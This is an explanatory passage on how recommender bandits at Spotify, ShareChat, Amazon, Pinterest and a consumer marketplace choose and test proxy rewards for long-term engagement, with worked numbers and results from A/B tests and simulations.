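| Celebrity interviews | 10% | 3 | 0.30 |
| Weekly history show | 6% | 8 | 0.48 |

The old ranking puts the interviews first, and the new one puts the history show first. Over 1,000 impressions, the history show brings 40 fewer discoveries but 180 more days of listening.

Maystre and colleagues call the two factors clickiness and stickiness. To estimate stickiness, they take everyone who discovered a show more than 60 days ago, anywhere in the app, and fit a regression that uses a person's tastes to predict how many days they came back to the show. They chose 60 days because it is long enough for a listening habit to form and short enough to measure in an experiment.

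### Why count only the recommended show?

Spotify presumably cares about a user's overall listening and whether they keep using the app, but one recommendation has a tiny effect on either. Maystre and colleagues compare measuring that effect to measuring what a single unhealthy meal does to a person's lifetime health.

They illustrated the problem with data from one of their A/B tests, which compared two recommendation policies that they knew performed very differently. The policies were still indistinguishable on total podcast minutes over 60 days, even with 2.56 million users. The standard error on that measure was over 350 times larger than that of an estimate based on discoveries and listening to the recommended show. Because standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, matching the second estimate's precision would take more than 120,000 times as much data.

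The narrower measure is right only if a recommendation has no side effects. But a new podcast may replace an old one, or a bad suggestion may annoy the user into closing the app. Maystre and colleagues acknowledge that such effects probably exist but leave them out to keep the system simple.

Spotify used a holdback group to check whether people would have found the shows anyway, which Netflix's play rate didn't account for. The system selected shows for users in this group but never displayed them. Those users were about a tenth as likely to discover the selected show, so nearly all discoveries of a recommended show can be attributed to the recommendation. This doesn't hold for shows that a user already knows. Someone who listened yesterday is likely to listen today whatever the app displays, and an analysis of three podcasts suggested that a reminder often has more effect on people who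 have been listening less.

### Two tests of the new score

The first A/B test used a banner that recommended one podcast per user for a week, in 12 markets. Editors had picked between 3 and 74 eligible shows for each market. For 37% of users, every policy in the test would have recommended the same show. Among the other users, those who got the new ranking were less likely to try the recommended show, but they listened to it for 81% more minutes over 60 days, on 32% more days. The average gain across all users was smaller because it included the 37% whose recommendation could not change.

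The banner test also supported the shortcut of training the stickiness model on people who discovered shows in many different ways, including search. The model's predictions matched the later listening of banner users almost perfectly, even though people who search for a podcast might well be keener than people who tap on a banner.

Maystre and colleagues then tested the score for nine weeks on a row of recommendations with tens of thousands of eligible shows, this time measuring podcast listening across the whole app. Total podcast minutes in the eighth week were 1.7% higher than under the old ranking, and listening to newly discovered podcasts over the first six weeks was 6.2% higher. With the new score, 5.4% more users made at least one lasting discovery, meaning a new show they played on three or more days and for at least two hours.

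The 1.7% gain is much smaller than the 81%, but it is better evidence that users listened more. If the recommended shows had only replaced other podcasts, total podcast listening wouldn't have risen, though the shows could still have replaced music. The gain took many weeks to build up, so a two-week test would have badly underestimated it.

### Nothing to learn from for 60 days

With the better target, the system can't estimate a new show's stickiness until two months after its release, because nobody has a 60-day record of listening to it before then. In the meantime, Spotify gave every new show the same default value.

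Because new shows shared a common default, the system ranked them only by how likely listeners were to click on them, which was the proxy it was meant to replace. If the two invented shows were new and the default were 4 days, the interview show would score 0.40 and the history show 0.24. More traffic wouldn't help, because even a million listeners on the first day would provide no complete record until day 60.

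The 2026 journal version of *Impatient Bandits*, by Zhang and colleagues, describes a remedy that uses the data arriving during a listener's 60 days, which it calls progressive feedback. After a week, Spotify already knows on which of the first seven days each early listener came back, and it can learn from records of many older shows what such a week usually leads to.

The method represents each listener by a trace, a row of 60 entries with a 1 for every day they played the show and a 0 for every other day. The reward is the sum of the row. The bandit then works as follows:

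1. Fit a prior on past shows. For each one, calculate the average trace, which gives the share of its discoverers who listened on each day. The average across shows describes a typical release. The differences between shows reveal which days go together, for example whether shows with many listeners on day 3 also tend to have many on day 40.
2. Treat the average trace of a new show as a random draw from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with that mean and those correlations. Treat each listener's trace as the show's average plus noise.
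3. Update the estimate every day. Someone who discovered the show five days ago contributes five entries, and the other 55 stay blank. Because the days are correlated, each new entry also changes the forecast for days that haven't happened yet.
4. Choose by Thompson sampling. For each user, draw one plausible average trace per show, add up its 60 days, and recommend the show with the highest total.

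The method has to estimate an average over many people, which a Gaussian describes well, even though it describes one person's zeros and ones poorly.

### One update, with numbers

Suppose that among past shows, 20% of discoverers listened again on day two, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between shows. Active days averaged 3.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the correlation between the two measures was 0.6. A new show has 100 discoverers, and 30 of them return on day two. The updated estimate of its active days is

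3.5 + [0.6 × 0.05 × 1.5 / (0.05² + 0.16 / 100)] × (0.30 − 0.20) ≈ 4.6.

The 0.16 is the variance of whether one listener returns, 0.2 × 0.8. Dividing it by the number of listeners gives small samples less weight. With 10,000 discoverers and the same 30% return rate, the estimate would rise to 5.3.

The remaining uncertainty matters as much as the estimate. The standard deviation was 1.5 days before the show came out, and it falls to 1.3 with 100 discoverers and 1.2 with 10,000. More discoverers can't reduce it below 1.2 that week, because day-two returns only partly predict later listening. The system has to wait for more days of listening data to reduce it further.

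Thompson sampling uses this uncertainty by drawing a random value from each show's estimated distribution and recommending the show with the highest draw. If a second new show has no listeners yet, its estimate is still 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the only other option is the show with 100 discoverers, the untested show gets about 29% of the recommendations. Upper-confidence-bound selection would pick the same show for every user until new data arrived, which is a bigger drawback when data arrive slowly.

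For the actual podcasts, early listening was a fairly good predictor of how often listeners returned. In an earlier version of the work, also called *Impatient Bandits*, McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) report that a quarter of shows averaged less than 2.6 active days and a quarter averaged more than 4.6. Given enough listeners, the first eight days accounted for half of the variation between shows, and the first month for 95%. Genre was much less useful for prediction, because shows differed more within categories than between them.

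Like the Globe's surrogate index, this method forecasts the long-term outcome from early behaviour. But it also tracks the forecast's uncertainty and replaces the forecast with actual listening data as the days pass, so early behaviour doesn't have to be a perfect surrogate.

### What is early listening worth?

Zhang and colleagues define the value of progressive feedback as how much incomplete traces reduce uncertainty about a show's 60-day average, beyond the reduction from complete traces. If the first weeks gave no information about the later ones, the value would be zero and the bandit would do no better than one that waited for complete traces. If the first weeks predicted the rest perfectly, the delay would effectively disappear.

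The value depends on how people listen, whichever algorithm makes the recommendations, so Spotify can estimate it from past shows before launching anything. Spotify can then use it to compare early signals.

Zhang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the bandit's expected regret on any given day. It equals the limit for a bandit that waits for complete traces, multiplied by e^(−value), plus a small rounding term. In the Gaussian model, e^(−value) is the standard deviation with the incomplete traces divided by the standard deviation without them. In the example with 10,000 discoverers, that is 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8, so one day of returns lowers the limit by 20%. If a month of data removes 95% of the variance, the standard deviation falls to √0.05, or about 22%, of its original value, and the limit falls by 78%. The proof assumes that the prior is correct. The regret may not fall by the same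 proportion as the limit.

### Simulations on real listening records

Zhang and colleagues compared the method with alternatives by fitting the prior to 200 shows released in late 2021 and running the bandits on 200 others released in early 2022. Each time a bandit recommended a show, the simulation drew the trace of a real person who had discovered that show. All the bandits used Thompson sampling.

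| What the bandit learned from | Regret |
|---|---|
| Each day's listening as it arrived | Only slightly higher than with no delay |
| Complete 60-day traces | High for 60 days, then improving |
| Whether listeners returned on day two | Kept accumulating |
| Each day's listening, without the fitted prior | About as high as when waiting for complete traces |

In simulation, a bandit that used the day-two return as its reward quickly settled on a few shows that were not the best, and its regret grew for as long as the simulation ran. The day-two return is still a sensible proxy, because it arrives almost immediately and, unlike a click, measures whether someone came back. The two versions of the work differ on the bandit's early performance. In the 2023 version, it roughly matched the full method for the first month, but in the journal version it did about as badly as a bandit that waited until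 day 60.

Suppose a history podcast releases one episode a week, so only 15% of the people who discover it listen again the next day, but on average they listen on 8 days. A daily news bulletin brings back 40% the next day, but its listeners average only 5 days. A bandit rewarded for next-day returns will keep choosing the bulletin, and more data will only make its estimates of the next-day return rates more precise.

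The full method also uses the day-two returns, but only as evidence about the 60-day total. It might favour the bulletin for the first week, but its estimates would change when the history show's listeners came back on the following Mondays.

Removing the fitted prior was a rather severe test. The replacement treated the days as unrelated, so the bandit could learn nothing about day 40 from a return on day two. It also gave the average for each day a standard deviation of 10, although that average is a share between 0 and 1. With 30 days still to come, their sum would have a standard deviation of 10 × √30 ≈ 55 days, far larger than any real difference between shows. The bandit would therefore choose almost at random until the traces were complete. The result shows that the method needs a good prior, but not how well it would do with a rough one.

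Spotify's catalogue also keeps changing. In another simulation, 60 shows were available at a time, and each day a new one replaced the oldest. Each show therefore left after 60 days, about when its first complete traces arrived. Waiting for complete traces did no better than using the day-two proxy, and learning from each day's listening led to less than half the total regret of either method.

### The live test

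Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test with hundreds of millions of users on a shelf of podcasts that each user hadn't heard before. Both groups got the click-times-habit score with the same clickiness model, but the stickiness estimates came only from complete 60-day traces in the control group and also from incomplete ones in the treatment group.

| Change relative to control, per impression | Recently released shows | All shows on the shelf |
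|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | nearly +30% | slightly lower |
| Active days over 60 days | over +50% | +7% |
| Minutes over 60 days | over +50% | over +10% |

Impressions rose by about 2% for recent shows and stayed level overall. The system recommended different recent shows, or the same ones to different people. Six months later, when Zhang and colleagues could calculate how sticky each show was, they found that the treatment had moved impressions from the less sticky half of recent shows to the stickiest ones.

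The rise in discoveries of recent shows can't account for the whole gain. If active days per impression rose by at least 50% and discoveries by at most 30%, the average discovery led to at least 15% more active days (1.50 / 1.30 ≈ 1.15). It is less clear why discoveries rose at all, since the treatment didn't change the clickiness model. Perhaps people are more willing to try the kind of show they would stick with, and the clickiness model's predictions did not yet reflect this for new releases.

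Across the whole shelf, the treatment led to slightly fewer discoveries but more listening, as in the earlier tests. An operator who judged it by discoveries would have rejected it. After further tests on other parts of the app, Spotify rolled the method out to all users.

### Limits of the live test

Spotify tested a version that ranked shows by their estimated score, without the random draws that Thompson sampling uses to explore, because exploration wasn't a priority for the team that ran the shelf. The test is therefore good evidence for learning from incomplete traces, but only the simulations provide evidence for Thompson sampling. Without exploration, an unlucky start can keep a good new show low on the shelf, but the model also learns from early discoveries elsewhere in the app.

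Those early discoveries may not be typical, though. The model assumes that people who find a show in its first week behave like people with similar tastes who find it later. Suppose a comedian launches a podcast and the first 1,000 listeners are fans who return on ten different days, while people who discover it through the shelf return on three. The system would recommend the show too widely until the newer listeners' traces corrected the estimate. The banner test found no such gap, but it used shows that editors had picked, and its stickiness estimates came from complete 60-day records.

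The gains in the live test also include only listening that began with a tap on the shelf. They exclude listening by a user who hears about a podcast there and searches for it the next day, and they don't subtract the listening lost when a user drops an old favourite to make time for a new show. The 1.7% rise in total podcast listening came from the earlier change of score, and Zhang and colleagues report no equivalent figure for learning from incomplete traces.

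The number of days a user listens to a show over 60 days is itself a proxy for satisfaction. Maystre and colleagues choose it on the hypothesis that recommendations satisfy people mainly by helping them form habits with particular shows. Counting active days favours shows that publish often. A six-part documentary that a listener finishes in three evenings and remembers for years counts for 3 days, while a daily breakfast news bulletin can count for 60. The paper's model also assumes that recommendations don't affect whether a user leaves Spotify, so a show that keeps someone on Spotify is credited only for the days they spend listening to it.

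## ShareChat: learning how much each signal should count

Spotify's score combines two predictions. A social media feed usually combines many more, such as the chances that a user will click on a post, like it or share it. The usual method multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. In this invented example, the feed predicts clicks and shares for two posts:

| | Click | Share | Score with weights 1 and 2 | Score with weights 1 and 8 |
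|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Post B | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.44 |

A scores higher with the first pair of weights and B with the second. B overtakes A when a share counts for more than five clicks, because A leads by 0.10 on clicks and B by 0.02 on shares. The feed shows the post with the highest score, so the weights define its reward. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) write in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* that Facebook and TikTok reportedly rank posts this way and that Twitter published its exact weights.

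Jeunen and colleagues worked at ShareChat, an Indian social media company. Its ranking model predicts nine kinds of behaviour, and each prediction has a weight in the ranking score. The company had first searched for the weights whose scores correlated best with retention, then adjusted them by hand over several rounds of A/B tests. Hand tuning worked but was slow and expensive because nine weights can be combined in so many ways.

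### Weights as arms

ShareChat's new method treats a whole set of nine weights as one arm of a bandit:

1. Give users randomly varied weights and record how likely each set was. ShareChat did this for 4.5 million users and logged three weeks of behaviour.
2. Calculate a reward from what each user did.
3. Estimate from these data what any other set of weights would have earned.
4. Pick the set with the highest cautious lower bound on its estimated reward, and compare it with the current weights in an A/B test.

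Jeunen and colleagues advise against drawing the random weights uniformly from a range. With nine weights, only 0.8⁹ ≈ 13% of uniform draws have every weight in the middle 80% of its range. Most of the data would then come from settings with at least one weight far from its current value, though the operator mainly wants to evaluate modest changes. A bell curve centred on the current weights gives more data on those changes.

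Step 3 is off-policy evaluation with a complication. At Comcast, many logged sessions had exactly the arm that a new policy would choose. Here, practically no user has exactly the nine weights under consideration, so the method counts users with similar weights:

V = Σ w_i r_i / Σ w_i

Here r_i is user i's reward, and w_i is the closeness of that user's weights to the candidate, divided by the probability density with which the system drew them. If the candidate gives shares a weight of 8, a user who had 7.9 counts for much more than one who had 3. Defining "close" narrowly makes the estimate noisy because few users count, while a definition wide enough to include everybody moves the estimate towards the average reward in the experiment, whatever the candidate.

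### Why the usual lower bound fails

Picking the candidate with the highest estimate would favour candidates whose estimates were high by chance, as with Comcast's models. The method therefore subtracts about two standard errors from each estimate before comparing them. A candidate estimated to be 10% better than the current weights, with a standard error of 2 points, has a lower bound of about +6%. Another estimated to be 30% better, with a standard error of 20 points, has a lower bound of about −9%, so the method picks the first.

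This works only if the standard error is right. The usual formula relies on averages of many observations following a bell curve. But a few users with rare weights close to the candidate can account for most of the estimate. If a sample includes none of them, the data show too little variation and the standard error comes out too small. Maximising the bound then tends to pick candidates whose uncertainty the formula understates.

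Jeunen and colleagues correct for this with the effective sample size, which estimates how many ordinary observations the weighted data are worth. In their best version, it is the sum of all the weighted rewards divided by the largest one. They then replace the number of observations N in the variance formula with

1 + N × (ESS − 1) / ESS,

where ESS is the effective sample size. This multiplies the estimated variance by roughly ESS / (ESS − 1). Suppose the weighted rewards add up to 55 and one user accounts for 50. The effective sample size is 1.1, so the variance grows elevenfold. If a thousand users contribute equally, it grows by only 0.1%.

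They tested the correction on simulated data with five weights, where the true value was known. At sample sizes up to about 10,000, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time. The best correction reached 95% with up to 60 times fewer observations on average. This makes the intervals reliable at smaller sample sizes, mostly by widening them, but it doesn't help the operator detect a small improvement with less data.

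### Which long-term outcome?

ShareChat describes its goal only in general terms, as long-term retention or growth. A count of retained users measures it fairly directly but is very noisy. In the offline test, the interval for the new weights' effect on retained users was so wide that it included a 300% increase, which no feed change could plausibly cause.

The team therefore used a proxy that it calls the learnt reward. In *Learning Metrics that Maximise Power for Accelerated A/B-Tests*, Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024) explain how ShareChat built it. The learnt reward is another weighted sum, but of ten things users did, such as sessions, active days, and positive and negative feedback. They chose the weights using 153 A/B tests from 2023 on two short-video apps, ShareChat and Moj. In 58 of these tests, the company knew which version was better for the goal outcome.

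An earlier method chose weights to maximise the average z-score, the measured difference between two versions divided by its standard error. A z-score above about 2 is statistically significant. Jeunen and Ustimenko show that maximising this average can favour a worse metric. A metric with z-scores of 8.00 and −2.58 in two tests averages 2.71, while one that scores 1.97 in both averages only 1.97. But the first metric significantly favours the worse version in one test, while the second favours the better version in both. They minimised p-values instead, which gives little credit for extra certainty in an easy case and heavily penalises a confident mistake. In tests left out of training, the resulting metrics never significantly contradicted a known outcome.

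Ratios did badly by this standard. If a change raises video plays from 1,000 to 1,100 and likes from 100 to 105, likes per play fall from 10% to about 9.5%, even though both counts rose.

The learnt metric was up to 78% more likely than the goal outcome to detect a real difference. When the company used it alongside the goal outcome and the best existing proxy, it needed only about an eighth of the users to reach the same confidence. But on its own, the learnt metric was not significantly better than the best existing proxy at detecting differences. A bandit trains on one reward, so it may miss much of the benefit of combining metrics.

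### Two live tests

The learnt reward showed a significant gain in the offline estimate for at least some definitions of "close", so the company ran two-week A/B tests on two platforms. The second test used different weights for different feeds within the app.

| Change relative to the hand-tuned weights (95% interval) | Platform A, 6.4 million users | Platform B, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
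| Learnt reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Next-day retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time spent | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |

The offline method found weights that raised the reward on both platforms, but retention clearly rose only on platform B. On platform A, any gain in retention was probably below 0.07%, which could mean that the reward was misaligned or that the true gain was too small to detect. The feed-specific weights may explain the better result on B, but so may other differences between the platforms. B's result is also for next-day retention, which is weak evidence of whether people stay for a year.

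Weights can also vary from one request to the next. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a contextual bandit at Pinterest that picks one of 49 combinations of two weights each time someone loads the home feed. The bandit raised successful sessions, those with at least one key positive action, by 0.11%. Fixing the weights at the bandit's averages raised them by only 0.02%, so most of the gain seems to come from adapting to the user.

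That bandit predicts two immediate results, saves and views of related Pins, and staff decide how to weigh them against each other. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't capture future engagement or retention. They report correlations of up to 0.999 between offline estimates and live results, but each correlation is calculated from only three policies. For the least active users, the correlation for saves was 0.93, yet two of the three policies were estimated offline to raise saves by 3.1% and 0.7% and instead lowered them by 1.4% and 2.4% when live.

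### Amazon: crediting everything that follows

On Amazon's shopping pages, product recommendations, advertisements, grocery banners and Prime Video promotions compete for the same space. Teams across the company use one shared ranking system, according to *Mitigating targeting bias in content recommendation with causal bandits*. Kanase, Zhao and colleagues found in *An Application of Causal Bandit to Content Optimization* that recommenders optimized for clicks and purchases on each team's own content often distracted customers from what they had come to buy.

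Amazon's bandit uses the same reward for every kind of content. It credits each item with the value of everything the customer does across Amazon within a set period. That period starts when the customer clicks the item (click-through attribution) or sees it (view-through attribution).

Suppose a customer sees a grocery banner, clicks on a film and then buys a $40 kettle. Click-through attribution credits the whole purchase to the film and none of it to the banner. View-through attribution credits the full $40 to each, although the customer may have wanted the kettle all along. Click-through attribution favours distracting content that attracts clicks. It also can't measure the effect of a change such as a larger product image, which may help a customer who never clicks on it. *Click A, Buy B* (Zeng, Jaspal and colleagues, 2025) describes a related error on an advertising platform. People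 there often click one product and buy another, so training on raw pairs of clicks and purchases rewards items that merely correlate with purchases.

Like h(x) in the first section, sales that would have happened anyway don't change the ranking if they depend only on the recorded context. But a row based on recent browsing may appear mainly to people who are already about to buy, for reasons the context doesn't fully record. Amazon therefore subtracts a prediction of what the customer would have spent without seeing the item. If the prediction is $38, the banner's credit falls from $40 to $2.

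The prediction can be wrong too. One version uses past sessions in which the system ranked the item but didn't show it, and Kanase and colleagues call this estimate biased. They also explored a safer method, which estimates the prediction from randomised trials.

In an A/B test, view-through attribution with this subtraction raised Amazon's measure of the shopping experience by 0.09% (p = 0.02) compared with click-through attribution without it. The test changed both the attribution method and the subtraction, so it can't separate their effects. In another test, crediting all later value raised the measure by 0.16% (p = 0.02) compared with a fixed, rule-based ranking. Two tests of view-through attribution for choosing image sizes each raised it by 0.01%, with p-values of 0.12 and 0.09. Amazon also used this measure as the reward and doesn't publish its formula, so these tests can't show whether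 the measure is good.

### Pinterest: searching for better signals

Learned weights can only balance the signals a system already has. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for new signals. They studied Pinterest users who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of these users were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The team trained a model to use one day's behaviour to predict which users would do this.

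Active users do more of almost everything, so the team also measured each action per Pin shown and compared it with the user's own recent habits. Clicks and light browsing across many topics then changed from good signs to bad ones, while saves, exploration of related Pins and deep engagement with varied topics remained good signs. These adjustments remove some of the bias from users who were already active, but someone planning a wedding may still save more Pins and return more often whatever Pinterest recommends.

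The team turned the results into three rewards and tested them on the home feed:

| Reward | What it counts | Successful sessions | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | Later downloads and screenshots in the session, with sooner ones counting more | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Shallow views (negative) | Pins that users open and abandon almost at once | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| New interests | Engagement with Pins unlike the user's earlier interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

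The reward for deeper sessions also raised weekly active users by 0.1%, a measure closer to the goal than those in the table. A session can count as successful if the user just opens a Pin, even though the second reward penalises some of those openings.

An earlier version of the negative reward penalised any opening shorter than one second. Overall results on the home feed improved, but over a longer period engagement and retention declined among less committed users. The feed was also drawing engagement away from other parts of the app. The team lowered the threshold to half a second for less committed users and retuned the reward's weight, and the trends in active users then stayed positive for both groups. The first version's proxy was misaligned only in some contexts, and the home feed's averages hid the problem.

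Pinterest's system is not strictly a bandit. Supervised models learn to predict most of these rewards from ordinary logs, and a separate search sets their weights in the ranking score. For new interests, the team instead doubled the weight of the relevant training examples. The method doesn't depend on random exploration or recorded propensities, so the A/B tests provide the main evidence that the rewards cause the gains.

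### What learned weights leave open

ShareChat's method uses randomised data to estimate how much a share should count, which removes much of the guesswork. The estimate applies to a particular ranking model, though. If an update halves the predicted click probabilities, the same click weight has half its former effect, and the operator has to collect new data.

Creators may also change what they post once they learn which behaviour the feed favours. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, consider how well a behaviour shows that users value a post, how hard it is for creators to manipulate, and how noisy predictions of it are. ShareChat's experiment accounts for the noise, but if creators can't tell which weights each viewer has, it won't show how they would respond to a permanent change.

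The chosen outcome may also be wrong. Suppose angry arguments bring people back the next day to read the replies, though most would rather have avoided them. A bandit rewarded for next-day retention would correctly learn to give comments a large weight. If the nine predictions are the same for an argument and a friendly discussion, the two will get the same score whatever the weights. The operator would need a new signal, such as whether users say the conversation was worth their time, and an outcome that differs between the two. Milli and colleagues used data on about 70 million links shared on Facebook to choose weights for user value, and found that those weights also reduced misinformation, though they had not been chosen to do so.

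## Marketplace notifications: a same-day reward against a 30-day goal

Pinterest had already run its first penalty for short views on the live feed when it learned that the penalty was driving some users away. Lee and colleagues at Thumbtack, an online marketplace for home services, instead looked for a faulty reward in logged data. They studied a contextual bandit that chose push notifications for a large, unnamed consumer marketplace. The bandit picked one of about five messages. The goal was a conversion, such as a purchase, within 30 days, but the bandit trained on a signal from the same day.

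Users who gave the same-day signal were more likely to convert, but the messages that produced the most same-day signals tended to have the lowest conversion rates. Across messages, the rank correlation between the signal and conversion was about −0.8, where −1 means exactly opposite orders. The bandit was therefore learning to choose the wrong messages, an example in a working product of the surrogate paradox from the first section. When Lee and colleagues measured the signal over a longer window, the correlation turned positive.

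One possible explanation is that some messages take effect faster than others. A message about an offer that ends tonight may bring many people into the app within hours, while a reminder about an unfinished project may bring in fewer people that day but more buyers over the next month.

Lee and colleagues propose five checks on a reward, to run in this order before anyone trusts an estimated gain:

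1. Alignment: do the reward and the goal outcome rank the arms in a similar order?
2. Need for personalisation: does choosing by context beat sending everyone the best single message?
3. Learnability: does the reward give the bandit enough information to learn at a useful speed?
4. Sound intervals: does the stated uncertainty of the estimates cover their likely errors?
5. Time budget: how long will it take to learn and then to measure the result?

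### Ranking messages by reward and by conversion

The alignment check requires users who were assigned messages at random. The marketplace had such a group from an A/B test that ran for several weeks. For each message, the analyst calculates the average reward and the conversion rate, then ranks the messages by each and compares the two rankings.

Lee and colleagues tested the check on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. Each user's reward was their conversion (1 or 0) plus an amount that depended on the message, plus noise. They gave the largest amounts to the worst messages. Here is a version with invented amounts and no noise:

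| Message | Conversion rate | Added amount | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 25% | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 30% | 0 | 0.30 |

Under any one message, the reward is exactly 1 higher for a user who converts than for one who doesn't, so the correlation across users is 0.94. Across messages, however, the reward gives exactly the reverse of the goal's ranking. In the noisier simulation by Lee and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, the correlation was +0.77 across users but −1.0 across messages, and the trained policy performed 50% below random choice. In a comparison case where the added amounts favoured the better messages, the correlation across users was similar, at +0.80, but the policy found the best message.

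The policy stayed 50% below random choice whether there were three messages or twenty, because the simulation always spaced conversion rates evenly from 10% to 30%. The worst message therefore always converted half as many users as the average one. The simulation shows that the check can detect a reversed reward, but an operator can't use it to estimate how much a reversed reward usually lowers conversion.

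A reward can also make a good change look harmful. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) simulates a treatment that raises the surrogate by 0.3, where each extra unit of the surrogate lowers the outcome by 0.3. The treatment also raises the outcome directly by 0.5, so its total effect is 0.5 − 0.09 = +0.41. An analyst who looked only at the effect through the surrogate would expect −0.09 and reject the treatment.

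### A warning from five messages

Lee and colleagues describe the marketplace result as a warning rather than proof, because it rests on five messages and one split of the data. If the reward and conversion were unrelated, a rank correlation as low as the observed −0.8 would still occur about 7% of the time, since 8 of the 120 possible orders of five messages give a correlation that low. The only statistically significant finding was that the messages differed in conversion.

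A warning can be enough reason to drop one candidate reward, since doing so has little downside. Lee and colleagues recommended removing the same-day reward, monitoring conversions directly and keeping the existing policy as a fallback. They did not show that the reward had reduced conversions, and none of the alternative rewards they evaluated clearly beat the policy already in use.

There is also a reason to take the −0.8 correlation across messages more seriously than the 7% suggests. If one message happens to go to slightly keener users, both its average reward and its conversion rate rise. When the analyst measures both on the same users, these chance differences push the correlation across messages towards the correlation across users. The correlation across users was positive here, so this effect would have made the −0.8 less negative.

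The same effect is a serious problem for a reward that passes. Suppose an operator unknowingly tests five copies of one message. Their results differ only by chance, so the expected correlation across messages is roughly the correlation across users. A reward like the simulated one, with a correlation of +0.77, would usually pass.

This effect can be large. In *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024), Netflix researchers plotted the estimated effects on a short-term metric against those on a long-term one for 96 comparisons. The slope was about 50% steeper with one million users per experiment than with 15 million. The true effects were the same, but the smaller samples had more random error common to both metrics.

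The remedy is to split each message's users at random into two halves, then measure the reward on one half and conversion on the other. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) uses such splits on an archive of 262 experiments. When the same customers were used to choose a treatment and to measure its payoff, the standard method's payoff looked more than twice as large as when different customers were used for each.

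Provenzano also found that the shared luck can be useful for ranking many candidate proxies. Candidates with more shared luck tended to be better proxies (a rank correlation of 0.65 across 69 candidates), so subtracting it made the ranking worse. This doesn't help the marketplace much, because its operator has to decide whether one reward is aligned at all.

A bandit can fail to pick the best message even when the true correlation is positive. Suppose the reward ranks the second-best of five messages first, the third-best second and the best third, and ranks the other two correctly. The rank correlation is +0.7, but a bandit trained on this reward sends the second-best message. The order can also differ for a group of users without showing in the averages, as it did for Pinterest's less committed users.

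### Reweighting rare trees

The other test with known answers uses public data on forest land. Each record describes a plot by 54 features, and the task is to choose which of seven types of tree cover grows there. A right choice counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. According to UCI's *Forest CoverType*, lodgepole pine grows on 283,301 of the 581,012 plots, so always choosing "lodgepole pine" is the best fixed arm and is right 49% of the time.

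As the proxy reward, Lee and colleagues used a classifier's confidence in each answer. They trained the classifier with extra weight on rare types, which is a common way to stop a model from ignoring them. The weight was (1/share)^γ, where share is the fraction of plots with that type. Raising γ made the reward favour rarer answers:

| γ | Weight of a willow plot relative to a pine plot | Correlation across arms | Policy compared with the best fixed arm |
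|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +1.0 | +50% (about 73% right) |
| 1 | 103 | +0.64 | – |
| 2 | about 10,600 | +0.21 | −27% (about 36% right) |
| 3 | about 1.1 million | −0.14 | – |
| 4 | about 113 million | −0.82 | −83% (about 8% right) |

The weights in the second column follow from UCI's counts, which include only 2,747 plots of cottonwood and willow. Lee and colleagues describe the reweighting as a routine mistake, which is fair for γ = 1, where every type gets the same total weight. But no sensible analyst would count one willow plot as 113 million pine plots, so the drop to 83% below the best fixed arm is the result of a stress test rather than a likely mistake.

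The correlation across individual plots was still +0.32 at γ = 2 and +0.05 at γ = 3, so an analyst who relied on it would have noticed nothing wrong. The correlation across arms was clearly negative by γ = 3. But at γ = 2 it was still +0.21, so an operator who treated any positive correlation as a pass would have launched a policy that was 27% worse than the simplest alternative.

### Does anyone need a different message?

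A contextual bandit takes more work to build and maintain than a single message for everyone. Lee and colleagues therefore compare it with two simpler options, a fixed message and a bandit that ignores context.

Differences in how people respond are not enough to make personalisation worthwhile. *When Is Heterogeneity Actionable for Personalization?* (Shchetkina and Berman, 2024) gives an example in which spending rises with income after message A and falls with income after message B. On average, A brings in 24.5 per customer and B brings in 26.5. The richest customers spend more after A than after B, so choosing the message by income raises the average to 26.9. In a second version, responses vary with income exactly as before, but choosing by income adds nothing because B brings in more at practically every income.

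Shchetkina and Berman also analysed two large experiments on messages encouraging people to get a flu shot. Personalising improved on the best single message by 4% in the first experiment and 18% in the second. Individual responses varied much more in the second, largely because the researchers had more relevant information about each person.

Lee and colleagues used a doubly robust estimate of how much the contextual policy would gain over the best fixed message. They tested it on two kinds of simulated users. In the first, each group of users had its own best message, which converted 40% of the group, and every other message converted 15%. The estimated gain was 72% with three messages and 143% with twenty, close to the true gains of about 71% and 146%.

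In the second, context made no difference, and conversion rates ranged from 17% to 23% depending on the message. The estimated gain was about zero with three messages and −5.9% with twenty. With five messages, however, the contextual policy beat random choice by 11.6%, but only because it sent the weak messages less often. An operator could have done that without knowing anything about the users.

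Comparing a bandit with random choice can therefore make personalisation look useful when it isn't. Comparing it with the message that did best in training can mislead too. In 31% of the simulated runs with five messages, that message was not the best one in the evaluation data. Sending it to everyone then does poorly, and a contextual policy does better just by spreading users over several decent messages, even for meaningless reasons.

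Lee and colleagues think this may have happened at the marketplace. Only the contextual policy beat random choice there, but its estimated gain over the best fixed message was close to zero. They attribute its advantage to avoiding a bad choice, though one split of the data isn't enough to confirm this.

The result of this check depends on how the analyst estimates the gain. When Lee and colleagues relied only on a model's predictions, they estimated a 32% gain with twenty messages, although the true gain was zero. The doubly robust version tends to underestimate the gain, so it might miss a small benefit. Even a large real gain shows only that some policy could achieve it, and the bandit still has to find that policy by learning from its reward.

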